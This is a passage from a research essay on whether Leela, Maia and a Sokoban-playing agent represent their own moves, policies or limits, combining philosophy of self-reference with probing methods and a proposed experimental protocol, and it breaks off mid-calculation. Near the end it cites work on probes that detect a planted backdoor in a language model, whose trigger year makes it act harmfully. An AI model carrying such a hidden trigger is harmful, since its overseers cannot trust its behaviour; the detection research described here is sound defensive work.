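Litman mainly studied forks that attack the king and queen at once, in positions where the fork was the network's top move at every rating. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth grew by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The average depth increased at each of the 18 steps.

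The heads that affect blunders also shift deeper as the rating rises, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though blunders become less probable, so greater confidence in the move can't fully explain the shift. For knight forks, one head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 contribute four to eight times as much at the top rating as at the bottom. A higher rating thus seems to add later calculations while keeping an early one.

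Litman notes that this matches a finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But using a deeper layer isn't the same as considering later moves. If Maia looked further ahead at higher ratings, we might expect a larger shift for longer mates. The shift exceeded that of the best other move in the same position by 0.15 layers for mates in one and 0.12 layers for mates in three, and the gap between those two figures is within the margin of error. The study therefore doesn't show that Maia looks further ahead at higher ratings.

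A low stated rating also leaves much of the network's information intact. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined the older Maia-2 in positions where it blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 concepts about the board, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. The researchers then retrained only the output layer, separately for each of 71 of these concepts. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share was still 80.0% when they trained the new output layers only on activations from the highest rating, so the activations at low ratings must hold much the same usable information.

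Jiao and colleagues chose positions that the network can solve at some rating, which favours this result. The 172 concepts describe only the present board, and the researchers leave multi-move plans for later work, so it is unknown whether Maia-2 represents future moves equally well at every rating.

*UniMaia* (2026) describes a related system that adds text-prompt control to a frozen Leela network. The strength of its play can differ from the stated rating. Its training included no ratings below 600, and at ratings far below that, its play partly becomes stronger again, probably because the underlying Leela network's own ability still affects its moves.

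### What ties the player to the network

In all these networks, the activations depend only on the weights and the input, so the representations of players and their skill do not change according to whether the network itself is playing. Leela encodes "the player" the same way whether a position comes from its own game or from a game between two people. Karvonen's model forms the same skill estimate from the same text, whoever made the moves. Maia's ratings describe whichever people the user wants it to imitate.

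The player represented in Leela's network is linked to Leela through training. Leela learned from games between similar networks aided by search, so the typical player in its data plays much as Leela does. Its value output seems to reflect this, giving low winning chances in positions where Leela is likely to miss the win. Maia and Karvonen's model both learned from players of many strengths, and distinguishing between those strengths improved their predictions. Leela's training games varied little in player strength, so it would have gained little from representing strength as something that could vary.

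## Whether representing one's own future moves is self-representation

When a probe decodes "rook to h4" from Leela's activations, the decoded information could involve Leela itself a great deal or not at all. It seems natural to call this Leela's own next move, because the rook belongs to the side to move and Leela is choosing for that side. To determine whether Leela is also representing itself, it helps to separate five things a network might represent.

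| Grade | What the network represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A fact about the game | a later move that the position allows or favours | once the pawn has taken the knight, the rook mates on h4 |
| 2. The player's piece | the player's pieces, or the figure that walks around the Sokoban board, as one kind of object among others | the figure is standing to the left of the box |
| 3. The system's policy | the moves this system would make, as distinct from good moves | Leela would retreat the queen here, although the sacrifice wins |
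| 4. The system's limits | how reliable its play is, or how far its calculation has got | the route for the last box is unfinished, so a push now is risky |
| 5. The system outside the game | the network as something that exists apart from the board | a program is choosing these moves, and its operators could switch it off |

An own-action representation is any internal information about moves the network will or would make. It can exist at the lowest grade. If Leela is going to play its rook to h4, information about that move is information about what Leela will do, even if the network stores it only as a good move for the side whose turn it is.

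A self-model requires more, because the system must represent its own policy, limits or computation as its own and use that representation. A network could therefore represent a policy that happens to be its own and still lack a self-model, if nothing in the network marks the policy as its own. Philosophers who have studied this extra condition in people disagree about how much it takes to meet it.

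### The case for self-representation

The Sokoban agent is the best example for the view that representing one's own future moves is self-representation. Its map of arrows is literally about its own behaviour, since Bush and colleagues could label the squares only after watching what the agent did. The map also guides that behaviour, because editing the arrows made the agent take a different route.

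Some philosophers accept equally modest forms of self-representation in living things. Bermúdez argues in *The bodily self* that the self-consciousness people express with the word "I" rests on more primitive forms that need no concepts or language. In his view, some of these are present in newborn infants, and they extend throughout the animal kingdom.

This view comes partly from the psychologist James Gibson's account of perception. When someone walks forward, everything in view streams past in a pattern that depends on how they are moving. Sight therefore carries information about the walker as well as the surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* quotes Bermúdez's conclusion that infants are "born into the first-person perspective".

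Leela's input also has a built-in perspective, because it always shows the board from the player's side. But even on the modest view, a perspective may not be enough. Bermúdez's *Ecological Perception and the Notion of a Nonconceptual Point of View* argues that Gibson's account must be supplemented to yield even a primitive self-awareness.

Bermúdez also gives three marks of first-person thought that a state can have without involving concepts. Kristina Musholt, a philosopher who disagrees with him about how to explain such thought, sets them out in a blog post, *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* (Musholt, 2015). They can be applied to the Sokoban agent one at a time:

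- The thought refers to the thinker, and not by accident. An arrow in the agent's map always concerns a step or push by that agent, since it is the only one on the board.
- It bears directly on action. The agent follows its arrows without first having to work out whom they are for.
- The thinker can't be mistaken about whom it concerns. The agent may plan a push that fails, but it can't mistake another player's push for its own.

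The philosopher Jenann Ismael offers a different standard, based on control. In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010), she describes a ship whose crew plots its position on a map, compares it with the destination, chooses a direction and sets the sails and rudder. The ship's movement changes the next readings, which the crew uses to plot its position again. Ismael calls this cycle a "self-representational loop". She contrasts it with a termite colony, which builds elaborate structures although each termite responds only to its immediate surroundings and nothing in the colony contains a plan.

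Ismael's ship differs from the termites because information from all its parts comes together on one map, and the commands come from that map. She supposes that each sailor follows a simple script without any view of the whole ship, and compares the sailors to the cells of a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell follows a local rule. The Sokoban agent's plan also grows locally, because the same small calculation runs at every square, using only that square and its neighbours. This alone doesn't make the agent more like the termites than the ship.

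The Sokoban agent meets this standard well. Its memory is laid out like the board, and it combines information from the boxes, targets and walls. The agent takes its next move from the plan at the figure's square, then updates the plan once the move has changed the board. Leela meets the standard less well because it keeps no memory between moves and has to rebuild everything from each new position.

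### The shopper, the amnesiac and the two gods

The case against self-representation starts from an example that at first seems to support it. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with a torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap. When he realised that he was the shopper, he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart.

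John Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, without realising that he was that shopper. The belief was about him, but it did not make him stop. A better description would not have helped either. If he had seen himself in a mirror without recognising himself, he could have pointed and truly said "he is making a mess", then pushed his cart faster to catch up. Only the belief he would express as "I am making a mess" explains why he stopped.

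Perry distinguishes the state a believer is in from what they believe by being in it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which leads them all to check their shopping carts, but each believes something about a different person. What the state is about depends partly on who is in it, so it needn't contain a description that picks that person out. Perry draws this distinction instead of concluding that the mind needs a special representation of the self.

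Lewis (1979) reaches a similar result in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* by imagining two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Finding out would add to either god's knowledge, even though both already know every fact about the world.

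Lewis's solution is that believing something means ascribing a property to oneself, such as the property of living on the tallest mountain. Even an ordinary belief about the world becomes a belief that one lives in a certain kind of world. Holton (2005) points out in a course handout that this puts the first-person element into the attitude, so the content of the belief doesn't have to include it. To believe that he lives on the tallest mountain, the god has to ascribe that property to himself, but he doesn't need an extra symbol for himself to do so.

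This closely fits Leela's input, which is the same whether White can play the knight sacrifice on g6 or Black can play its mirror image on g3. In Lewis's terms, the resulting activations correspond to a property that either player can have, being able to mate with this rook. The activations don't record which player has it in a given game.

Lewis also discusses a case of Perry's, in which a madman called Heimson believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may be in exactly the same state as Hume, yet only Hume was right. Leela's activations are likewise the same whether it is playing or someone is using it to analyse another game. If the activations meant "I will play the rook to h4", they would be right in Leela's own game but wrong in the other, where Leela makes no moves. It is simpler to say they mean only "rook to h4 for the side to move".

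### The argument in steps

In another paper, from 1986, Perry explains how a thought can concern something it doesn't represent. He imagines an isolated people who know of no place but their own. When they say it is raining, they mean that it is raining there, and they close their windows. But they need no idea of the place, because their remarks about rain never concern anywhere else.

Musholt applies this to perception. Someone who sees a tree gets information about where it is relative to them, and can reach for it without representing themselves as the person it is near. The world always appears from the perceiver's own perspective, so representing the perceiver as well would be an unnecessary burden. Musholt therefore distinguishes having "a perspective on the world" from representing it as a perspective.

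Applied to Leela, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state can concern a system and guide it correctly without any part that stands for the system, provided that the system's situation always settles whom the state concerns.
2. A system needs such a part only when it has to tell itself apart from other things, as Perry had to tell himself apart from other shoppers.
3. Leela's input always shows the position from the side of the player about to move, and its output is always a move for that player.
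4. Leela therefore never has to work out which player it is choosing for. A state that means "rook to h4" guides it just as well as one that means "I play rook to h4".
5. So the fact that Leela finds such moves and acts on them is no evidence that any part of its activations stands for Leela.

The second step's condition holds in an example from Lewis. An amnesiac called Lingens is lost in a library. He has learned that one amnesiac is lost at Stanford, where the way out is down, and another at Harvard, where it is up. To decide which way to go, he has to find out which of the two he is, and no further fact about the libraries will settle that by itself. Leela never faces this kind of choice, because although the best move in chess depends on whose turn it is, the labels in the input already specify that.

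The argument concerns evidence and doesn't prove that Leela has no self-representation. Its weakest step is the second, because training doesn't reliably remove everything a network could do without. A network might develop a representation of itself as a by-product of something else. But researchers would then have to find it directly, since the network's play wouldn't reveal it.

The argument also weakens Bermúdez's third mark. Musholt points out that it makes sense to call a thought immune to mistakes about its subject only if the thought represents a subject. The Sokoban agent can't attribute its arrows to the wrong player, but the recipe instruction "Add the salt" can't misidentify the cook either, because it doesn't mention the cook. In the discussion below her post, Musholt concedes that she may not have a convincing argument that her opponents can't explain this immunity another way.

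For the Sokoban agent, the third step needs more care, because its input marks the figure's position on the board. This mark resembles the "you are here" dot on a public map, which Ismael (2011) uses to explain self-location in her *Précis of The Situated Self*. In her account, a system that models itself separates how the world is from its own situation and treats that situation as variable. The agent meets part of this condition, since the figure can start on different squares of the same level and the plan has to change accordingly.

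However, the agent only has to find out where the figure is. There is only one figure, so the agent never has to find out which one its moves control. Lewis discusses W. V. Quine's problem of a cat that wants to escape from a dog onto a roof. If the world contains two similar cats, one safe on a roof and one in the dog's jaws, a description of the world doesn't settle whether the cat has what it wants. A designer could create the same problem in Sokoban by adding a second identical figure, with one figure free and the other walled in, and letting the agent control only one of them. To plan well, the agent would have to represent one of them as the figure it moves. None of the studies includes such levels, and an agent trained with a single figure has no reason to learn the distinction.

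### A line Leela does not play

The forgotten puzzles are a problem for the claim that a decoded future move represents what the network is going to do. In these puzzles, Leela represents the rook mate that would follow a queen sacrifice, but then retreats the queen, so it never plays the rook move.

A defender of self-representation can reply that people also think about actions they decide against. "If I gave up my queen, I would mate with the rook" is a thought about me, even if I keep my queen. So the puzzles rule out reading the decoded move as a plain forecast of what Leela will play, but it could still represent what Leela would play after the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles where the move Leela would make at that point is also the best one, so the probe results can't show whether the decoded move represents what Leela would play or which move is best.

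### One network on both sides

In self-play, Leela makes the moves for both sides. When it chooses White's knight sacrifice, its input labels Black's pawn as the opponent's. Counting a later move as Leela's own simply because Leela will make it would ignore this distinction and make Black's pawn capture as much its own as White's rook mate.

Lewis provides a possible defence. He describes a man who lies awake wondering what time it is. The man knows which night it is and that he spends all of it awake, so he isn't ignorant about his life as a whole. Lewis concludes that we should sometimes treat a brief stage of a person as the believer, such as the stage at 3:49 a.m. that doesn't know it is 3:49. By analogy, the self in Leela could be a single forward pass, which chooses a move for one side and then ends.

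This justifies the word "mine", but the word refers to the side to move rather than to the trained network, which is the self in question. The same network, with the same weights, weaknesses and policy, computes White's move and then Black's, yet the labels treat those moves as belonging to different players. Representing a move as "mine" therefore involves only the role of the side to move, which belongs to the second grade.

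Self-play also makes it harder to tell a model of the opponent from a model of the self. If Leela's activations contain an accurate forecast of Black's reply, that is also a forecast of what the same network will do on Black's turn. The network would then be using information about itself as information about an opponent.

### Sokoban boards without the agent

Bush and colleagues tested their agent on levels with its figure removed. The network still received the walls, boxes and targets as input and could update its memory, but its moves had no effect. None of its training levels had lacked the figure.

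The agent formed plans anyway. In the five published examples, the researchers read the map over the first six steps and found routes that connected boxes to targets. They take this as evidence that the agent has learned to search for ways to connect boxes with targets on any board that contains both. They found the same on boards with five or six boxes, although the agent had trained with four.

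The agent can do nothing on these boards, so the map can't be a correct forecast of what it will do. The network also doesn't need to locate the figure before working out a box's route. So at least part of what Bush and colleagues call the agent's plan looks like a fact about the board, namely that this box can reach that target by this path.

However, this doesn't settle whether the network represents itself, because a person can look at a printed Sokoban level with no player on it and still think "I would push this box to the right". The published maps also show only the arrows for boxes. The arrows for the figure's own steps would be more informative. If they disappeared along with the figure while the box routes remained, one part of the plan would depend on the figure's position and another wouldn't.

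Another result from the same study suggests that there are two such parts. On ordinary levels, the agent's plans for its own movements contain many more mistakes on average than its plans for the boxes, mostly at steps where it isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent mainly plans routes for the boxes and adds its own movements where it needs them. If so, the part of the map most directly about the agent is secondary to the part about the boxes.

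On some boards without the figure, the agent formed a plan and then, for unexplained reasons, lost it entirely many steps later. Perhaps having the figure on the board helps keep a plan active, or perhaps any plan fades if nothing on the board changes for long enough. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by holding the figure still on the board for the same number of steps. When the team did this for five steps, the plans improved, but the losses on the empty boards took more than five steps to appear.

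### Whether pacing requires a thought about thinking

The Sokoban agent walks in circles when its plan is poor, which gives it more time to calculate. This behavior looks like the best candidate for a representation of its own limits, since a person who did the same might be thinking that they hadn't worked the problem out yet.

But the behaviour doesn't require that thought, since the figure may wander because an unfinished plan doesn't strongly favour any direction. Training could have reinforced this behaviour because hasty pushes lose points, without the agent representing that it needs time. People also take longer over harder sums without necessarily noticing that they are slower.

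Pacing would show a self-model only if the agent had an internal signal that its plan was unfinished, separate from the plan itself, and this signal affected whether it waited. Changing the signal without changing the arrows would then make an agent with a complete plan hesitate, or one with a poor plan push too early. Nobody has found such a signal, and the probe for loops was not a test for one.

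### How far the evidence reaches

Both systems represent later moves as facts about the game. In many of the selected puzzles, this information affects Leela's choice of its current move. In the Sokoban agent, researchers have redirected the agent's behaviour by changing this information.

The networks also represent the player's pieces as distinct from other objects, though this is a minor achievement because the input already marks them. Othello-GPT had to infer which discs belong to the side to move, but it doesn't play for either side. A network can therefore learn to distinguish "mine" from "theirs" even when none of the pieces are its own.

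It is still unclear whether either system represents its own policy. The puzzles don't distinguish Leela's moves from the best moves. The Sokoban map does sometimes contain a bad push that the agent goes on to make, but this doesn't show that the agent represents its policy, because the map causes the push. A mistaken plan that the agent carries out will match its behaviour, just as a wrong turning marked on a driver's route will match where the car goes. To represent its policy as distinct from good play, the agent would have to represent both that the push is bad and that it is likely to make that push.

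Leela's value output comes somewhat closer to self-representation, since it tends to be low in won positions where Leela is likely to miss the winning move. This could be a trace of Leela's policy or of its limits. More simply, the value output was trained on game results, and positions of this kind may often have ended badly. The network could learn that without representing which moves went wrong or who made them.

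The evidence that the system represents its own computation is weaker still. Pacing shows that the agent benefits from extra time and learned during training to take it, but both facts have simpler explanations than that the agent represents its own thinking.

There is no evidence that either network represents itself as something outside the game. Nothing in a chess position or a Sokoban level refers to the program, its weights or its operators, and knowing about them wouldn't have improved the network's score. Even a network that did represent the program would also need something that marked the program as itself. Without that, it could represent that someone was about to switch the program off and do nothing about it, just as Perry kept following the trail until he realized he was the one leaving it.

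The overall answer therefore depends on which definition of self-representation one adopts.

| What counts as self-representation | Sokoban agent | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Information that is in fact about the system's future moves | yes | yes, in many of the selected puzzles it solves |
| Such information when it also guides action directly | yes | partly, since it affects the present move, but nobody has used it to make Leela prepare a different later one |
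| A map on which the system locates itself and by which it steers (Ismael) | largely | no, because it keeps no map between moves and its point of view is fixed |
| A part that stands for the system, as opposed to information that merely concerns it (Musholt) | no evidence | no evidence |
| A self-model as defined above | no evidence | no clear evidence |

Much of the disagreement between Bermúdez and Musholt is about what to call the same information. Both accept that perception gives an animal information about its own position and what it can do, and Musholt denies only that this amounts to representing the self. The Sokoban arrows can be used to predict or change a network's moves whether or not they are called self-representation.

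The distinction matters for what else the network can do with the information. A system with a part that stands for itself could, in principle, attach new facts to that part and draw conclusions from them, as Perry did when he learned that he was the messy shopper. Nothing of this kind has been observed with the Sokoban arrows. They guide the agent's pushes, and the map has no place for facts about the agent that don't affect its route.

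## How probing could show that a network has no self-model

Experiments on Leela and the Sokoban agent have not found a self-model, but they weren't designed to look for one. The obvious way to look would be with a probe. A researcher could record Leela's activations on many positions, label each position by whether Leela goes on to make a mistake, and train a probe to predict the label from the activations. Neither success nor failure of the probe would establish whether Leela represents its own limits.

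### When the probe succeeds

The probe may have learned the task by itself. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave the same probes a control task, in which each distinct word has a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. As in the Hex study, selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

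| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the widest one learns random tags almost as easily, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo.

A control task for chess would have to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. Leela presumably makes more mistakes in complicated positions, so the probe could predict mistakes by detecting complexity alone. To test this, a researcher could group positions by their number of legal moves and shuffle the mistake labels within each group. A probe that detects only the number of legal moves would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

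*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind on language models. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same point. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in area under the ROC curve for one model and 0.26 for the other.

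Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts learned random tags with 74% accuracy, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by this measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to control tasks because they favour probes that are bad at memorising, and memory is part of knowing a language.

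They also raise a deeper problem. Write $x$ for the input, $h$ for the activations and $z$ for the label. The mutual information between $h$ and $z$ is the amount by which knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $z$:

$$I(h;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the label depends on the network only through the input, then

$$I(h;z) \le I(x;z)$$

By the data-processing inequality, a calculation can lose information about the label but can't create any. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the activations of the language model BERT contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does.

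The inequality applies to Leela's mistakes too. Leela always chooses the same move in the same position, so the board determines whether it errs, and the activations can't contain any information about its mistakes that the board lacks. A successful probe can therefore show only that the network has made the information easier to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues point out that nobody had a rigorous definition of "easier".

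This problem has come up in research on language models. In one line of work, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations, which looked like evidence of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether the task required access to those activations. One set of labels rated, on a three-level scale, how strongly a model favoured its own knowledge over a false statement in the prompt. The models had predicted the level correctly 46% to 48% of the time, while a linear classifier given only the input codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50% to 57% of the time.

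### When the probe fails

A failed probe is even harder to interpret, because a probe can establish only a minimum. If $H_q(z \mid h)$ is the probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, then

$$I(h;z) \ge H(z) - H_q(z \mid h)$$

A probe's accuracy gives only a lower bound on how much information the activations contain. If the probe does no better than chance, that bound is zero, and the activations may still contain the information. Barez and colleagues therefore list "not encoded" among the conclusions that researchers shouldn't draw from low accuracy.

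The researcher may have probed for the wrong variable, as happened with black and white discs in Othello-GPT. For example, Leela might represent how settled its choice is rather than whether the choice is a mistake.

The network may also encode the information non-linearly. Suppose one activation is 0 whenever Leela's move is sound, and either +1 or −1, equally often, whenever the move is a mistake. Its average is 0 in both cases, so a linear probe finds nothing, even though the activation's square is always 0 for sound moves and 1 for mistakes.

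Finally, a probe may miss information because it has too little training data. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more BERT's activations reveal about parts of speech than simple word codes do. The true difference can't be negative, because the activations also identify the word. Yet the estimate was −4.2% for Turkish and −3.5% for Tamil, because the probes, trained on a limited sample, had not learned to extract all the information.

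Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, whereas Hewitt and Liang prefer selective ones. Selectivity matters more for the claim that a network has a self-model, because a complex probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading a self-model from the network. For the claim that a network has no self-model, the main concern is that the probe might be too weak to detect one. That claim therefore calls for strong probes of several kinds, and for results that have stopped improving as the probes' training data grows.

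### A label that never changes

Many facts about a network are the same in every position. Leela always has 15 layers, and it is always Leela. If $z$ is the answer to "is this network Leela?", it equals 1 on every forward pass. A label with only one possible value has no uncertainty, so

$$H(z) = -1 \cdot \log 1 = 0, \qquad 0 \le I(h;z) \le H(z) = 0$$

If the answer is yes in every case, a probe that always answers yes is right 100% of the time, even when its input is random numbers. Leela might still represent the fact, perhaps as a fixed pattern in its activations, but a probe couldn't detect this because it works by finding differences between cases with different answers.

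Researchers would have to create the differences themselves.

| What the researcher varies | What the probe predicts | What else could make it succeed |
|---|---|---|
| How often random moves replace the agent's own | the rate of replacement | strange moves are visible on the board |
| The number of updates before each move | how long the agent has had to think | memory changes with every update |
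| Which part of a layer is switched off | where the damage is | damage leaves traces in any network |
| Which of several trained networks is playing | that network's particular weakness | the networks differ in many unrelated ways |

If the researcher chooses at random which part of the network to damage, the board contains no information about the choice, so a probe on the raw board performs at chance. This removes the problem with Leela's mistakes. But the activations can still, for trivial reasons, show which part was damaged.

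In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave language models nine numbered sentences and added a large vector to the activations for one of them. They then used a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Chance accuracy was 11%, and the probe was right 37% of the time on an untrained model with 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the probe reached 98%, while the model's own answers to the same question were still at chance. The fully trained base model answered correctly 90% of the time.

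The untrained network can't have learned a self-model, so its activations must reflect the disturbance only because each layer passes its results to the next. A probe for damage in Leela would probably succeed for the same reason. Its success would be evidence of a self-model only if the damage were easier to detect in Leela's activations than in those of an untrained copy with the same damage, and if Leela used that information.

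The other methods also have limits. Randomly replacing moves can't reveal anything about Leela, because Leela keeps no memory of the move it selected. The Sokoban agent could in principle compare its plan with what happened, but training would have done little to reinforce this unless the agent's moves had sometimes failed. Separately trained networks are difficult to compare because they may store the same information in different ways. Barez and colleagues report that probes lose accuracy even when applied to a different snapshot of the same network. Slightly retrained copies of one network would be easier to compare, provided the researcher tests the probe on copies that were not used to train it.

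Labels such as "Leela will make a mistake here" vary from position to position, so they are better suited to testing whether a network represents its own policy or limits.

### A positive test in language models

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) show one way to test whether a model knows its own policy. They asked language models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers first trained each model on facts about its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the models rely only on such facts, both should predict the first model's behaviour equally well on new tasks.

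Each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model predicted it. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o reached 49.4% on itself, and Llama reached 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training examples didn't close the gap.

The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so its predictions had partly changed along with its behaviour.

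The advantage was limited to short answers. Models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a challenge would sway its answer, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better, at 76.5%.

Critics accept the measurements but dispute their interpretation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that two models with different training data or learning biases might each predict themselves best because of those differences, without introspecting. Singh and colleagues add that a model could work out its answer and then check whether that answer is even. The model would then have access that an outsider lacks without needing to represent anything about itself. Binder and colleagues themselves suggest that this kind of self-simulation is the likely mechanism.

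*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but not that these results show models are aware of their own processing. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more positive, reporting that leading models have privileged access to their own policies without special training for it. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), judges the overall evidence mixed.

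Game-playing networks can't answer questions, but a researcher can make the same comparison with probes. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether each of three language models would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. On ordinary test sets, a model's own activations predicted its success little or no better than the other model's did. But the models agreed on which questions they got right about 75% to 80% of the time, so a probe could often predict one model's success by detecting another's.

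Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions where exactly one of the two models was right. A model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still gave none on mathematics. Selecting disagreements puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because the other model's success is misleading when it always coincides with the first model's failure. This could explain part of the advantage on factual questions, but probably not all of it, since the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics.

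### A protocol for Leela

Applied to Leela, these lessons suggest six steps:

1. Choose what kind of self-model to test for.
2. Find positions where Leela's own move differs both from the best move and from the move of an equally strong network.
3. Train probes for all three moves.
4. Build a network that does have a self-model, and check that the probes detect it.
5. Erase any information that might belong to a self-model, and measure the effect on play.
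6. Report how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether Leela represents its own policy. The present move is no use as a label, because the last layers must contain it in order to output it, so the researcher uses the third move instead. The researcher can find Leela's own third move by running Leela on the later position, the best move by running a long tree search, and a rival move by running a separately trained network of equral strength. The test needs positions where these three moves all differ. If Leela's third move is wrong in 20% of positions, and the rival network makes a different mistake in a quarter of those, then 5% of positions qualify, and finding 10,000 of them would take 200,000 positions.

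Each result would suggest a different explanation.

| Third moves that probes can read from Leela's activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the best move | Leela represents a fact about the game |
| Only Leela's own move | Leela has misjudged the position |
| Leela's own move and the rival's, equally well | Leela represents tempting moves in general |
| The best move and Leela's own, but not the rival's | Leela may represent its own policy |
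| None | no sign of a policy representation, if the probes are good enough |

Even the fourth result would only be suggestive, since Leela could consider two lines without representing either as the one it would play. Baseline probes on the raw board, an untrained copy of Leela and a third trained network would show whether the information is specific to Leela. The researcher would not have used the third network's moves to select the positions, so it would not have the handicap that affects the comparison by Ashuach and colleagues.

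### Planting a self-model

Step 4 checks whether the probes can detect a self-model. The researcher could retrain a copy of Leela to predict its own third move, mistakes included, and feed the prediction into the layers that choose the present move. With further training, the copy might learn to avoid a promising sacrifice because it would misplay the follow-up. It would then be using a representation of its own policy. The researcher would run the same probes on this copy, without using any knowledge of where the prediction is stored. If the probes missed it, their failure to find a self-model in the original Leela would not be evidence that none exists.

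Barez and colleagues describe a successful search for a planted property in a language model. The model behaved normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in its input, and then it behaved harmfully. A simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99, although the probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

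The researchers who built that probe think it worked because the trigger changed the activations so noticeably that many directions would have revealed it. A self-model that developed on its own might be much weaker than a planted one. Anyone testing for a self-model should therefore plant self-models of different strengths and report the weakest one the probes can detect.

### Erasing the information

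If a probe does find something, the researcher still has to test whether Leela uses it. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes from the activations $h$ whatever lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If erasing the information makes play worse, the network may have been using it. The researcher should also check whether erasing other directions of similar importance does as much damage.

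A new probe may still find the information along a different direction. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula that prevents this for linear probes while changing the activations as little as possible. Its simplest version uses the correct label for each case. Let $z$ be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a sound move, let $p$ be the share of mistakes, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations in the two groups. The formula then becomes

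$$h' = h - \delta\,(z - p)$$

If half the moves are mistakes, shifting the activations for mistakes by $-\delta/2$ and the others by $+\delta/2$ gives both groups the same average. Once fitted, the standard version doesn't need the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that, for a yes-or-no label, this version rescales the activations and then removes at most one direction.

A good deal of information can remain after erasure. In the earlier example, where mistakes produce +1 or −1 and sound moves produce 0, the averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also warns that a linear score can still rank cases correctly after erasure. Suppose sound moves always produce 0, while mistakes produce +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a random mistake scores higher than a random sound move 90% of the time.

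A network may play the same after erasure even if it had been using the erased information, because it may store a second copy or reach the same decision another way. The negative result is much more convincing if erasure removes the advantage that the planted network gained from its self-model but has no effect on the original Leela.

### What the numbers would exclude

Suppose that, for each of the 10,000 selected positions, a probe receives Leela's third move and the rival's in random order and has to pick Leela's. Guessing gives 50%, with a standard error of

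$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005$$

or 0.5 percentage points. If the probe scores exactly 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 51%. The researcher can then exclude an advantage of more than about one point for this probe on positions of this kind. For a comparison with a probe on another network, the limit is about 1.4 points if the two probes' errors are independent.

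A small average advantage could still hide something important. If Leela represented its own policy in only 1% of these positions, and the probe read it perfectly there, overall accuracy would be

$$0.99 \times 50\% + 0.01 \times 100\% = 50.5\%$$

The test would usually miss this, so the researcher should also separately test the positions where self-knowledge would be most useful, such as those where a good plan depends on a move that Leela tends to get wrong.

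The number of networks matters as well. Training starts from random parameters, so one run might produce a self-model and another might not. Suppose a proportion $q$ of runs produces one and the probes never miss it. The chance that five independent networks all lack it is $(1-q)^5$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest proportion compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

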